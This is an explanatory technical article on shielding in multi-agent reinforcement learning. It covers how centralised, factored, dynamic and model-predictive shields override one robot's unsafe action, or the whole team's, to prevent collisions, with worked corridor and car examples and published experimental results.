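# Overriding one agent's unsafe action in multi-agent reinforcement learning

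## What does it mean to override one agent in a shared environment?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot's controller, observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where they learn and act side by side. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) lists traffic management, robotic control and autonomous driving among the applications of this approach. In all three, a single bad action can wreck a machine or injure someone, so a designer may add a monitor that checks the agents' proposed actions before the agents take them. If the monitor predicts a crash, the designer can replace the action of the one agent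 that seems to cause it, switch the whole team to cautious actions, or stop the run.

### The Markov game

The usual formal model is the Markov game, which has n agents, a set of joint states that each describe the whole environment, including all agents, and a set of actions for each agent i. At every time step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the tuple of their choices, a = (a¹, …, aⁿ), is the joint action. The environment then moves from state s to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and gives agent i the reward Rⁱ(s, a, s′). Both P and Rⁱ depend on the entire joint action, so no agent has a transition of its own. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents with five actions each have 125 joint actions, and ten have almost ten million.

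A policy maps the state an agent observes to a probability for each of its actions. An episode is one run, from a starting state until the task is finished or time runs out. The return is the sum of rewards in an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a fully cooperative game, the agents share one return, and each agent's success depends on what the others do.

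*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the most common way for teams of this kind to learn. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use information that no single agent will have at execution. This information often goes to a critic, a network that estimates how good a joint action is in a given global state. At execution, the agents no longer use the critic, and each acts on its own observation and whatever communication the designer permits (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A monitor that checks joint actions before they happen needs every agent's proposed action in one place, which decentralised execution does not provide by default.

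### Safety specifications, and why a penalty does not enforce them

A safety specification states that something bad must never happen. In the simplest case, it is a list of states that the system must never enter, such as "two robots closer than the sum of their radii". It can also span several time steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. Every violation of such a rule shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. "The robot eventually reaches its goal" is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of failure proves that the robot will never arrive.

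The obvious way to teach an agent such a rule, subtracting reward when it breaks the rule, does not guarantee that it will comply. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe two agents in a corridor who earn 10 points for reaching a target cell and lose 1 point for a collision. They point out that the penalty cannot prevent collisions during learning, since the agents have to try unsafe actions to learn that they are penalised. Even after training, an agent that maximises expected return will break the rule whenever the reward for doing so is large enough. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) add in their survey, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that even an agent that always picks the best action it knows is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones.

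### The shield for a single agent

A shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a safety violation. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to single-agent reinforcement learning. Their shield requires the designer to supply a safety specification and a model of the environment. The model can be coarse, covering only what matters for safety, but it must include everything the real environment might do that affects safety.

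An algorithm uses these inputs to build a game between the agent and its environment, which it treats as an opponent. It marks all unsafe states as lost, then works backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force the agent into a lost state, until there are none left to add. The remaining states form the winning region, and an action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system inside that region. This is how a shield plans ahead. If a car is heading for a cliff, the shield has to intervene at the last point where braking can still prevent the fall, which is long before the edge.

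Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because, at 94, six more litres could flow in before the valve can be closed.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-posed shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, the shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces any unsafe choice with a safe action. Post-posed shielding works even with a trained policy that can't be retrained, and the agent doesn't need to know the shield exists. Overriding one agent in a team is post-posed shielding applied to that agent's entry in the joint action.

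Designers can choose which safe action to substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any fixed safe action, or the highest-ranked safe action if the agent supplies a ranking. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user supply a fallback function, which may return a fixed braking action or the safe action that the agent values most. The shield should interfere as little as possible, overriding only actions that are dangerous according to its model.

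Sometimes no safe action exists. This cannot happen inside the winning region, because every state there has at least one action that keeps the system inside. But a system may start outside the region, or leave it because the model was wrong, and then a safe action is no longer guaranteed. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for such states, such as braking or landing, and lower safety requirements where no shield can meet the original ones. Pranger and Könighofer's shield offers the least risky actions available. These measures can limit damage, but they don't make the state safe. A shield also doesn't correct errors in its own model, so if the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

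A shield also cannot always guarantee safety. A delivery drone cannot rule out that another aircraft will fly erratically, and a shield that blocks every action with any risk might leave the drone with no allowed actions. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the estimated chance of a later violation stays below a threshold. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because small permitted risks add up over an episode. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both keep the total risk within a given limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Its example has two branches, each with a risky action. Taking the risk on one branch keeps the overall chance of disaster within the limit of one half, but taking it on both makes disaster certain. The shield observes only the branch the agent is on, so it cannot tell whether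 the policy would also take the risk on the other.

A robust shield instead addresses uncertainty about the model itself. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each exact transition probability with a set of possible ones and protects against the worst case in that set. If the designer learned the sets from samples, the guarantee holds with a confidence chosen in advance.

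### Backup policies and recoverable states

Solving a safety game for every state in advance takes a lot of computation in large environments, and it quickly becomes infeasible for robots with continuous positions and speeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed checking only the next state, while the robot runs. The method needs a backup policy, a simple controller designed only to keep the robot safe. For a car, the backup policy may just brake hard.

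A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, keeps the system safe and brings it within a fixed number of steps to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. The car can stay safe indefinitely once it has stopped clear of any obstacle.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall 45 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so its present state is recoverable. The learned policy proposes holding that speed for one more second, which would leave the car 25 metres from the wall and still needing 40 to stop. That state is not recoverable, so the shield rejects the proposal and brakes immediately, while the car can still stop in time.

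At every step, the shield simulates applying the learned action once and then following the backup policy, and checks whether the system comes safely to rest. If it does, the robot executes the learned action. Otherwise, it executes the backup action, which is safe because the robot's current state passed the test one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at every step, so a robot that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one. The robot does not have to come to a full stop, since Bastani's shield returns control to the learned policy as soon as the test succeeds again.

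The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the designer knows them exactly. With random disturbances such as wind, one simulated run is not enough to establish that the backup controller will recover. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, instead sample many runs of the backup controller and accept a state only if recovery succeeds with high probability.

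### Three robots, three responses

*MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extends this method to teams and illustrates it with three robots driving through a space with an obstacle. If all three follow their learned policies, the middle robot will hit the obstacle, while the left and right robots are in no danger. The middle robot is the flagged agent, meaning that the monitor attributes the predicted violation to its proposed action.

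Under a team-wide backup, every agent switches to its backup policy as soon as the monitor flags any one of them. A designer gets this rule by treating the team as one large robot and applying the single-agent method unchanged. All three robots brake, so the left robot loses time because of a danger that didn't involve it.

A per-agent override replaces only the flagged agent's action, so the middle robot brakes and the others carry on. In this scene, the right robot would then run into the middle one, so the shield has to flag the right robot too and make it brake. A chain like this, in which overriding one agent makes another unsafe, is called a cascade. Here it ends after two robots, and the left one drives on towards its goal. Zhang and colleagues find the agents that must brake by repeating the recoverability test for the whole team after each switch.

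Early termination ends the episode when a violation has occurred or is about to. No robot receives any reward after that point, and how the missing rewards affect learning depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of the state where the episode ended. In a simulator, the three robots return to a starting position. Real robots keep rolling when an episode ends, so a designer who relies on termination also needs a way to stop them.

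| Response | Left robot | Middle robot, heading for the obstacle | Right robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-agent override | Follows its learned policy | Brakes | Brakes, to avoid the middle robot |
| Team-wide backup | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Early termination | Episode over, no further reward | Episode over, no further reward | Episode over, no further reward |

### Which agent is the unsafe one?

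This scene is easier than most because the obstacle does not move, so the middle robot is clearly the one that has to change course. The right robot is a harder case because its plan became dangerous only when the shield changed what its neighbour did.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe a corridor with no obstacles, where a blue agent and an orange agent occupy neighbouring cells, with blue on the left. Each can move left, move right or stay. Three of the nine joint actions end in a collision: orange moves left while blue stays, blue moves right while orange stays, or the two move towards each other. Whether orange can safely move left therefore depends on blue. The move causes a crash if blue stays but does no harm if blue also moves left. Safety is a property of the joint action, and the specification alone does not determine which agent is at fault.

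When blue stays and orange moves left, the shield in their example makes orange stay and penalizes it. This follows their rule of minimal interference, under which a shield acts only when it must and changes as few agents' actions as possible. But if the corridor has room, moving blue left would also prevent the collision while changing only one action, so the rule doesn't determine which agent to override. If the two agents move towards each other, halting only one fails because the other still moves into it. Overriding only one would require making it retreat, so a shield that can only halt agents must halt both.

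## When a joint action is unsafe, whose action should the shield change?

In most conflicts between the blue and orange agents, more than one correction would prevent the collision, so the designer needs a rule for choosing one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built such a rule into a centralised shield, a single component that checks all the agents' proposed actions together before any agent moves.

### How the centralised shield works

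The designer begins with an observation function, which reduces the joint state to what matters for safety. The corridor has six cells, with blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. The observation is the distance d, blue's cell number minus orange's, which is −1 here.

The designer then supplies two finite automata, which are diagrams of states connected by labelled arrows. One, the environment abstraction, records how each joint action changes the observation. For example, (stay, left), where blue's action comes first, changes d from −1 to 0, while (left, left) leaves it at −1. For a team of search-and-rescue robots, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest building the abstraction from low-resolution satellite images of the terrain. A planner could not work out complete routes from such images, so the robots would still have to learn the details.

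The other automaton encodes the safety specification and enters a failure state when the agents break it. In the corridor, the specification forbids d = 0, the three colliding joint actions when d = −1, and their mirror images when d = 1. It has to name joint actions because a rule about distance alone would miss the collision under (right, left), where the agents would swap cells and d would jump from −1 to 1 without being 0.

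A synthesis tool combines the two automata into a two-player safety game. Each game state g pairs a state of the abstraction with a state of the specification. In every round, the environment supplies an observation l, the team answers with a joint action a, and the game moves to the state δ(g, l, a). The tool solves this game much as it would for a single agent, except that the whole team is now one player. The winning region W therefore contains the states from which the agents can stay safe indefinitely if something coordinates them. At each time step, the shield applies an output rule:

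- If δ(g, l, a) lies in W, output a unchanged.
- Otherwise, output a joint action ā for which δ(g, l, ā) lies in W and which differs from a in as few agents' actions as possible.

Together, these two lines define minimal interference, and shields for single agents need only the first. The environment executes the actions the shield outputs and computes the rewards from them. The shield also adds a fixed penalty for each agent whose action it changed.

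Every joint action the shield outputs leads to a state in W, and W contains only safe states, so the team never reaches an unsafe state as long as the abstraction is correct. This holds for any learning algorithm, because the shield needs only the agents' proposed actions.

### Fewest agents changed is not the mildest change

When the two agents are side by side, six of their nine joint actions are safe. The table shows whose action each of them would change in two conflicts.

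| Safe joint action (blue, orange) | Changed if they propose (stay, left) | Changed if they propose (right, left) |
|---|---|---|
| (stay, stay) | Orange | Both |
| (stay, right) | Orange | Both |
| (left, left) | Blue | Blue |
| (right, right) | Both | Orange |
| (left, stay) | Both | Both |
| (left, right) | Both | Both |

When blue stays and orange moves left, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield halts orange and gives it a penalty of 1, but the output rule equally permits (stay, right) and (left, left). The choice may depend on something as trivial as the order in which the software lists the actions. The shield penalizes whichever agent's action it changes, so if it had picked (left, left), it would have penalized blue for standing still. The penalty is therefore not evidence that the agent receiving it caused the danger.

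If the agents propose (right, left), stopping only one of them is still unsafe, so the only safe corrections that change a single agent's action are the retreats (left, left) and (right, right). The output rule counts changed agents and ignores how much each one loses, so it excludes (stay, stay), although many designers would consider that correction milder. Under (stay, stay), each agent ends up one cell short of its intended position, whereas under a retreat one agent reaches its intended position and the other ends up two cells from its own.

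A retreat is also safe only if the retreating agent has room to move. If the abstraction records only the distance between the agents, it classifies (left, left) as safe everywhere, but when blue is in cell 1, the wall keeps it in place and orange runs into it. A designer who wants to allow retreats has to include the walls in the abstraction, whereas stopping both agents is safe in any cell.

Stopping both agents can leave them stuck, because the joint state does not change. If both policies are deterministic and depend only on that state, the agents will propose the same colliding actions at every step, and the shield will stop them each time.

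### Putting a price on interference

The designer can break the tie between blue and orange by deciding in advance whose actions are more costly to change. *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) proposed this before the centralised shield for reinforcement learning appeared. Its interference cost is zero when the shield changes nothing and positive otherwise. A Boolean cost is 1 for any interference, so halting both agents costs the same as turning one of them round. A counting cost is the number of agents whose actions the shield changes, which corresponds to the second half of minimal interference. The designer can also give the agents different weights. If changing blue's action costs 3 and changing orange's costs 1, the shield changes orange's action in both of the corridor's conflicts.

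Bharadwaj and colleagues tried such weights in a simulated warehouse where three drones carry packages. The safety rules allowed only one drone at a time in a row of shelves or at the charging station and required a minimum distance between flight paths. They penalized interference with one drone more heavily, so that the shield would redirect the other two wherever possible.

They also summed the penalty for interfering over time, from when the shield first interferes until it can accept the agents' proposals again. This can favour changing two agents' actions once over changing one agent's action five times in a row. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' rule counts each step separately, so it does not allow for this trade-off.

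Planning over time makes the shield harder to compute, because the designer has to assume a limit on the number of consecutive wrong proposals, and the game's states have to include a count of them. In the warehouse, raising this limit from two to five enlarged the game from about 41,500 states to about 750,000. Finding the optimal shield took 2 hours and 44 minutes instead of 50 minutes, on top of an hour for solving the basic safety game.

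Fixed weights settle ties, but the shield then changes the same agent's action every time. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore define a fair shield, using minimal correcting sets. A group of agents is a minimal correcting set if changing their actions can restore safety and changing only some of them cannot. In both corridor conflicts, blue alone is such a set, and so is orange alone. A shield is fair if, whenever it has infinitely many opportunities to spare an agent by changing others' actions, it spares that agent infinitely often.

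A shield can satisfy this requirement even if it overrides blue 999 times out of 1,000, and the requirement doesn't constrain finite episodes. A designer who wants the agents to share the overrides within an episode needs a stricter rule, such as overriding them in turn.

### One shield per region

The safety game has to cover every joint action in every joint state, so the computation needed for a centralised shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on their grid maps.

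Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the map into regions and gives each region its own shield, which monitors whichever agents are there at the time. In the corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and the other covers cells 4 to 6. To cross the border, an agent makes two requests, one to leave its old region and one to join the new one. Each shield checks the actions and requests in its region and replaces unsafe ones with a default action, such as staying put. The agent crosses only if both shields approve; otherwise it takes the default action.

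When blue stays in cell 3 and orange tries to enter it from cell 4, the left-hand shield rejects orange's request to join. The right-hand shield may allow orange to leave, but the two decisions conflict, so orange stays in cell 4.

Each shield has to allow for its neighbour blocking a departing agent, which would then stay where it is. This keeps the regions safe but slows traffic. If a third agent wants to move into cell 4 as orange leaves, the right-hand shield must hold that agent back until orange has gone. A centralised shield could let both move at once.

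The same caution applies when blue and orange try to swap cells across the border. Each shield must allow for the possibility that the departing agent fails to leave, so it blocks the agent trying to enter, and both agents stay where they are. Factored shields therefore produce (stay, stay), which the fewest-agents rule excludes. They also have to exchange outputs at every step, so they cannot run without communication.

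### What the shields did to collisions and reward

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both designs on four grid maps with two agents. Each agent earned 100 for reaching its target and lost 1 per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The agents learned with CQ-learning, in which they act independently except where they have detected a conflict. Each factored shield covered a block of three by three cells. The results are averages over ten evaluation episodes after 1,000 training episodes, repeated in ten independent runs. Each table entry for steps and reward lists the unshielded, centralised and factored results in that order.

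| Map | Shortest route | Steps | Reward | Collisions without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 / 7.03 / 7.31 | 89.53 / 93.85 / 93.74 | 0.40 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 / 12.08 / 13.20 | 88.96 / 88.44 / 84.88 | 0.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 / 28.38 / 29.96 | 30.38 / 73.94 / 37.96 | 0.90 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 / 11.97 / 14.02 | 84.78 / 88.44 / 83.77 | 0.30 |

Both kinds of shield eliminated collisions on every map. With the centralised shield, the agents also took fewer steps and earned more reward than without a shield on three of the four maps. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions may make learning more stable. On the fourth map, Pentagon, the agents needed about one more step and earned half a point less, but these differences are too small to mean much over ten runs.

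The largest gain, on the MIT map, calls for some caution because CQ-learning seems to have had particular trouble there, and the shield helped it recover. Independent Q-learning, a simpler method in which each agent ignores the others, reached a reward of 77.33 on that map with no collisions and no shield. It did far worse elsewhere, averaging 72.60 collisions on SUNY.

Factored shields performed worse. With them, the agents scored lower than without a shield on Pentagon and SUNY, and 36 points lower than with the centralised shield on MIT. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues mention the delay at borders as one reason for such losses. On MIT, the delay can explain only about 1.6 of the 36 points, because the agents took 1.6 more steps and lost one point per step. The rest may come from wall collisions or the shield's own penalties.

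The same experiments tested whether a larger collision penalty could replace the shield. With independent Q-learning, raising the penalty did not eliminate collisions, and the agents took longer to reach their targets. On MIT and SUNY, some agents learned to give up on the target because trying to reach it risked a collision.

For larger teams, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues combined factored shields with MADDPG, a deep-learning method that trains each agent with information about the others. Four agents crossed an open space in two scenarios, Cross and Antipodal. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in Cross (roughly once per hundred episodes) and 14,419 times in Antipodal (roughly seven times per ten episodes). The shielded agents never collided. They earned similar reward to the unshielded agents in Cross but less in Antipodal. Each collision reduced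 the reward by only 1 point, so the reward hardly reflected the collisions that the shields prevented.

### Shields that merge and split

Borders that are useful while agents are far apart get in the way when they meet, so Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the borders move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it could reach within the next k steps. When agents come close, an algorithm groups them and computes one merged shield, which can check their joint actions without join or leave requests. When they separate, the merged shield splits again, which saves computation. If all agents gather in one place, the method becomes centralised shielding, with the same growth in computation.

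On grid maps with four agents, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields took fewer steps and earned more reward. Xiao and colleagues also tested dynamic shields in a continuous environment, where agents have momentum and need time to brake. On a task of spreading out to separate targets, twelve agents with dynamic shields scored −129 without colliding. A control barrier function, which is a safety filter for continuous actions, also prevented all collisions but scored −138. Agents that only received penalties for collisions scored −141 and collided 38.2 times on average. With four agents, the control barrier function scored slightly higher than the dynamic shield, at −75 against −77. Xiao and colleagues see their method's advantage growing with the number of agents, but the results varied by about ten points from run to run, so the evidence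 for this trend is weak.

The dynamic shield's safety guarantee is also weaker than Xiao and colleagues suggest. They argue that every action is safe because some shield always covers the next k steps. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that looking only k steps ahead does not ensure safety beyond them. A robot may be safe for the next k steps but already moving too fast to avoid a crash at step k + 1. A newly computed shield would then start from a state where no action can prevent the crash. This hardly matters on a grid, where agents can stop at once, but if agents have momentum, k has to be large enough to cover the braking distance.

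In a further experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the agents no longer had a braking action, and the shields used a model of the environment's dynamics that the agents had learned. The safety rate, measured per time step, stayed above 90 per cent but fell short of the collision-free results with known dynamics. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a learned model can undermine the guarantee.

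### Choosing among several safe replacements

Xiao and colleagues' shield replaces an unsafe joint action with an arbitrary safe default. This drops the fewest-agents rule and leaves open what the overridden agents should do instead. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) shows with a single agent how much that choice can matter. The researchers trained an agent to cross a small grid, then blocked its usual path with new obstacles. When the shield replaced every unsafe move with a stop, the agent halted in front of the obstacle and never reached its goal.

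The shield can choose a better replacement by using the agent's own policy. Heck and colleagues remove the unsafe actions from the policy and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If a policy gives "right" a probability of 0.6, "stay" 0.3 and "left" 0.1, and "right" is unsafe, the agent stays with probability 0.75 and moves left with probability 0.25. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the return from each action, so the shield can pick the safe action with the highest estimate, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But these estimates can be misleading if the agent learned them before a new obstacle appeared or without a shield.

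Jin and colleagues deal with this by predicting how much reward the agent can still get while the shield is active. If the policy is not safe for the next N steps, their algorithm copies the agent's estimates for nearby states and updates the copies by simulating moves in a model of the environment, with the shield correcting every unsafe move. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest updated estimate, after a final safety check. With N = 0, the agent got stuck in a loop near the obstacle. With N = 1, it found a way round, and its paths from several starting positions were on average 6 per cent longer than the shortest ones. With N = 2, they were 5 per cent longer, but each step took about 50 per cent more time to compute than with N = 1.

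The predictive shield does not always do better. In a second test, a gate on the agent's path stayed closed until the third time step. The stop-only shield made the agent wait at the gate, which happened to be the best action, while the predictive shield sent it on slightly longer paths. Jin and colleagues note that the predictive shield would have done better if the gate had stayed closed longer.

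Their method also relaxes minimal interference, since it steps in when it predicts danger several steps ahead instead of waiting for the last safe moment. They argue that waiting can make an agent oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the late intervention but replaces the fixed backup action with a planned one. Its planner looks for a path through recoverable states that maximises the reward along the path plus a learned estimate of the reward after it.

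Neither method transfers directly to a team, because the other agents move. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle moving one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in their grids. A centralised shield receives every agent's proposed action for the next step, but it has to predict or assume their later actions.

Multi-agent pathfinding, where many robots have to reach their goals on a shared map without colliding, has a practical way of ranking replacement actions for whole teams. Many of its policies learn by imitating a planner instead of through reinforcement learning, but they face the same problem when two proposed moves conflict. In *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019), a robot whose move would cause a collision stays idle, and if two robots would swap places, both stay idle. *Work Smarter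 Not Harder* (2024) says that earlier work usually freezes the agents involved. A frozen agent can block another, which then has to wait as well, so a single stop can spread to many agents.

*Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (2024) attributes part of the problem to such a shield considering only an agent's chosen action and waiting, even when the policy would accept other actions. Its alternative, CS-PIBT, gives every agent a priority and ranks all of the agent's actions by their probability under its policy. If a high-priority agent tries to enter a cell that another agent occupies, the occupant inherits the high priority and must move elsewhere. If it cannot, the algorithm backtracks, and the first agent tries its next choice. As a last resort, all agents can wait.

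In the corridor, these rules resolve (right, left) without an arbitrary tie-break. If blue has the higher priority and its first choice is "right", it takes cell 4. Orange can't stay there or swap places with blue, so it has to move right, and the result is (right, right). Only one agent's action changes, as minimal interference requires, and the priorities determine which one.

*Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) cites several recent studies in which shielding with CS-PIBT substantially improved learned policies. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) also finds that it often improves results, but cautions that the improvement may come from the shield rather than the policy. When CS-PIBT overrides an agent, the agent's action may no longer match what its policy learned to do, and two policies may rank differently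 with the shield than without it. A fair test of a learned policy therefore has to report results both with and without the shield.

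## How can a backup policy take over one agent while the others carry on?

Unlike an agent on a grid, a moving car keeps rolling for several steps after a shield makes it brake, so whether braking is safe depends on where the car stops and what the other cars do in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues handle this with multi-agent model predictive shielding (MAMPS), the method used in the scene with three robots and an obstacle. Before the robots act, MAMPS simulates what would happen if the whole team braked one step later.

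### What the shield checks

In MAMPS, the state x contains every robot's position, speed and heading, and all goals and obstacles. Robot i is safe in x if it stays at least a required distance from every obstacle and every other robot, and the team is safe if every robot is safe.

In a stable state, a simple controller can keep the team safe indefinitely. For robots that can stop, a stable state has all of them at rest at a safe distance from one another, and the controller keeps them there. A shield that relied on stable states alone would accept an action only if everyone were at rest afterwards, so robots that start at rest could never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a recovery policy, which tries to bring a robot to a stable state. Theirs brakes as hard as possible. A robot's backup policy uses the recovery policy until the robot is stable, then switches to the stable controller.

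Suppose every robot follows its backup policy from a given state. The state is recoverable for robot i if robot i then stays safe until it is stable, and recoverable for the team if this holds for every robot. One simulation shows whether the state is recoverable for each robot separately, and the shield uses these results to choose which robots to brake. Bastani's single-agent method, applied to a team, gives one yes-or-no result for all the robots together.

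In their running example, Zhang and colleagues count a robot as stable only if the whole team is safe at that moment. Taken literally, this could mean that one robot's simulated crash makes uninvolved robots count as unstable too. Their general definition lets each robot have its own set of stable states. The car examples below follow that definition, counting a car as stable once it has stopped and keeps its own distances.

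### The greedy loop

A switch bᵢ is 1 when the learned policy controls robot i and 0 when the backup policy does, so b = (b₁, …, b_N) describes the whole team. Ideally, among the vectors that lead to a recoverable next state, the shield would pick the one with the largest sum b₁ + … + b_N, which leaves as many robots as possible on their learned policies. The fewest-agents rule for discrete shields also minimizes the number of overridden agents, but here the backup action is the only possible replacement.

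There are 2^N such vectors, and checking all of them takes too long for large teams. Zhang and colleagues use a greedy loop instead:

1. Set every switch to 1.
2. Simulate one step with the current switches, then let every robot follow its backup policy. If all robots recover, execute the actions for that first step.
3. Otherwise, set the switch to 0 for every robot that does not recover, and go back to step 2.
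4. If step 3 changes no switch, set all of them to 0, which is the team-wide backup.

Every failed pass either puts at least one more robot on backup or switches directly to the team-wide backup. With N robots, the loop therefore needs at most N + 1 simulations from a recoverable state. For ten robots, that is 11 simulations, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination of robots on backup.

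Step 4 handles cases in which the loop gets stuck. Suppose a slow car proposes to pull into the lane of a fast one. In the simulation, the slow car soon stops in the lane and counts as recovered, and the fast car hits it a few steps later. The loop flags the fast car and switches it to backup, which makes it brake, but it still cannot stop in time. No switch changes after that, because the fast car is already on backup and the slow car still counts as recovered. Putting the whole team on backup prevents the collision because the slow car then never pulls out.

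### A cascade in a line of cars

Cars A, B and C drive in a line at speed 3, or three cells per step. Braking cuts a car's speed by 1 each step before the car moves, so a car at speed 3 rolls two cells, then one, and stops after three cells in total. The gap between two cars, or between a car and an obstacle, must never fall below 1. A is at position 0 with an obstacle 5 cells ahead, B is 3 cells behind A, and C is 8 cells behind B. All three propose to hold their speed.

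The current state is recoverable because if every car braked now, A would stop at 3, B at 0 and C at −8, with the obstacle at 5. The loop then lets as many cars as possible hold their speed for one more step.

| Pass | Brakes now | Positions after this step (A, B, C) | Where the cars would come to rest (A, B, C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 3, 0, −8 | 6, 3, −5 | A hits the obstacle |
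| 2 | A | 2, 0, −8 | 3, 3, −5 | B hits A |
| 3 | A and B | 2, −1, −8 | 3, 0, −5 | All recover |

In the first pass, only A fails. B would stop three cells behind where A comes to rest in the simulation, so B's plan is safe as long as A keeps going. In the second pass, A brakes and B does not, and the gap between them shrinks from 3 to 2, then 1, then 0. Neither car recovers in this simulation, but A is already on backup, so only B switches. In the third pass, C holds its speed and would still stop five cells behind B. The shield executes this combination, with A and B braking and C carrying on.

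A team-wide backup would have made C brake too for an obstacle 16 cells away, because the first pass had already failed.

The overrides last only one step. In the next step, A and B are moving at speed 2 and C at speed 3. If each proposes to keep its current speed, the loop flags A again, but this time B can keep going for a step and still stop exactly one cell behind A, so B gets control back while A is still braking.

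### Why the team stays safe

Suppose the team is in a recoverable state x. Any combination the loop accepts has passed the check, so the next state is recoverable too. It remains to show that the loop always finds such a combination.

Since x is recoverable, the backup policies would lead the team through a sequence of safe states x₀ = x, x₁, …, x_T that ends in a stable state. The sequence from x₁ onward is also safe and ends in a stable state, so x₁ is recoverable. The team reaches x₁ if every switch is 0, and the loop tries this all-zero vector when everything else has failed. By induction, a team that starts in a recoverable state visits only recoverable states, all of which are safe.

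If the team is already stable, dropping x₀ leaves no states, so the argument also requires the stable controller to keep the team in a stable state. Braked robots meet this condition by staying at rest. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three methods of this kind, includes the condition in its definition of a backup policy. The policy must bring the system into a target set within a fixed time without leaving the safe states, and then keep it in that set.

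The proof also shows that a per-agent override is safe only while the team-wide backup remains available. The shield lets C carry on for one step because all three cars could brake together from the next step. If one agent ignored a later order to brake, the safety check would no longer be valid for its neighbours.

The proof makes four assumptions, and each of them can fail in practice:

- As with a single robot, the dynamics must be deterministic and the model exact. If A's brakes took one step longer to respond than the model says, A would run into the obstacle although the previous state had passed the check.
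- The shield has the full state. A fourth car that it does not know about, driving between B and C, would appear in no simulation.
- One computer receives all proposals, runs the loop and sends out the overrides within a single time step. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* objects that this central shield keeps MAMPS from scaling, even with the greedy shortcut.
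- The team starts in a recoverable state. If an obstacle suddenly appears three cells ahead of A, even immediate braking is too late. The published loop would then repeat the all-backup check for ever, so an implementation needs an extra exit that simply brakes.

### When the loop brakes too many cars

Two identical cars, 10 cells apart, drive towards each other, each at speed 3. If both hold their speed for another step, the gap falls to 4. Even if both then brake, the gap closes to 0 within one more step, so neither car recovers. The loop therefore flags both cars, and they brake now and would stop 4 cells apart.

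One of the two cars could have carried on. If the left car brakes now and the right car starts braking one step later, the left car travels 3 cells before it stops and the right car travels 6. That leaves a gap of exactly 1, which the rule allows. An exhaustive search over the four possible vectors would have found this solution and its mirror image. The greedy loop misses both because a predicted collision counts against both cars, and the loop never gives control back within a time step.

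A designer could remove some of this excess with at most N further simulations. After the loop finishes, the shield could switch the overridden robots back to their learned policies one at a time and keep each change that passes the check. This would return one car to its learned policy in the head-on case, but none in the line of cars, because A and B both have to brake.

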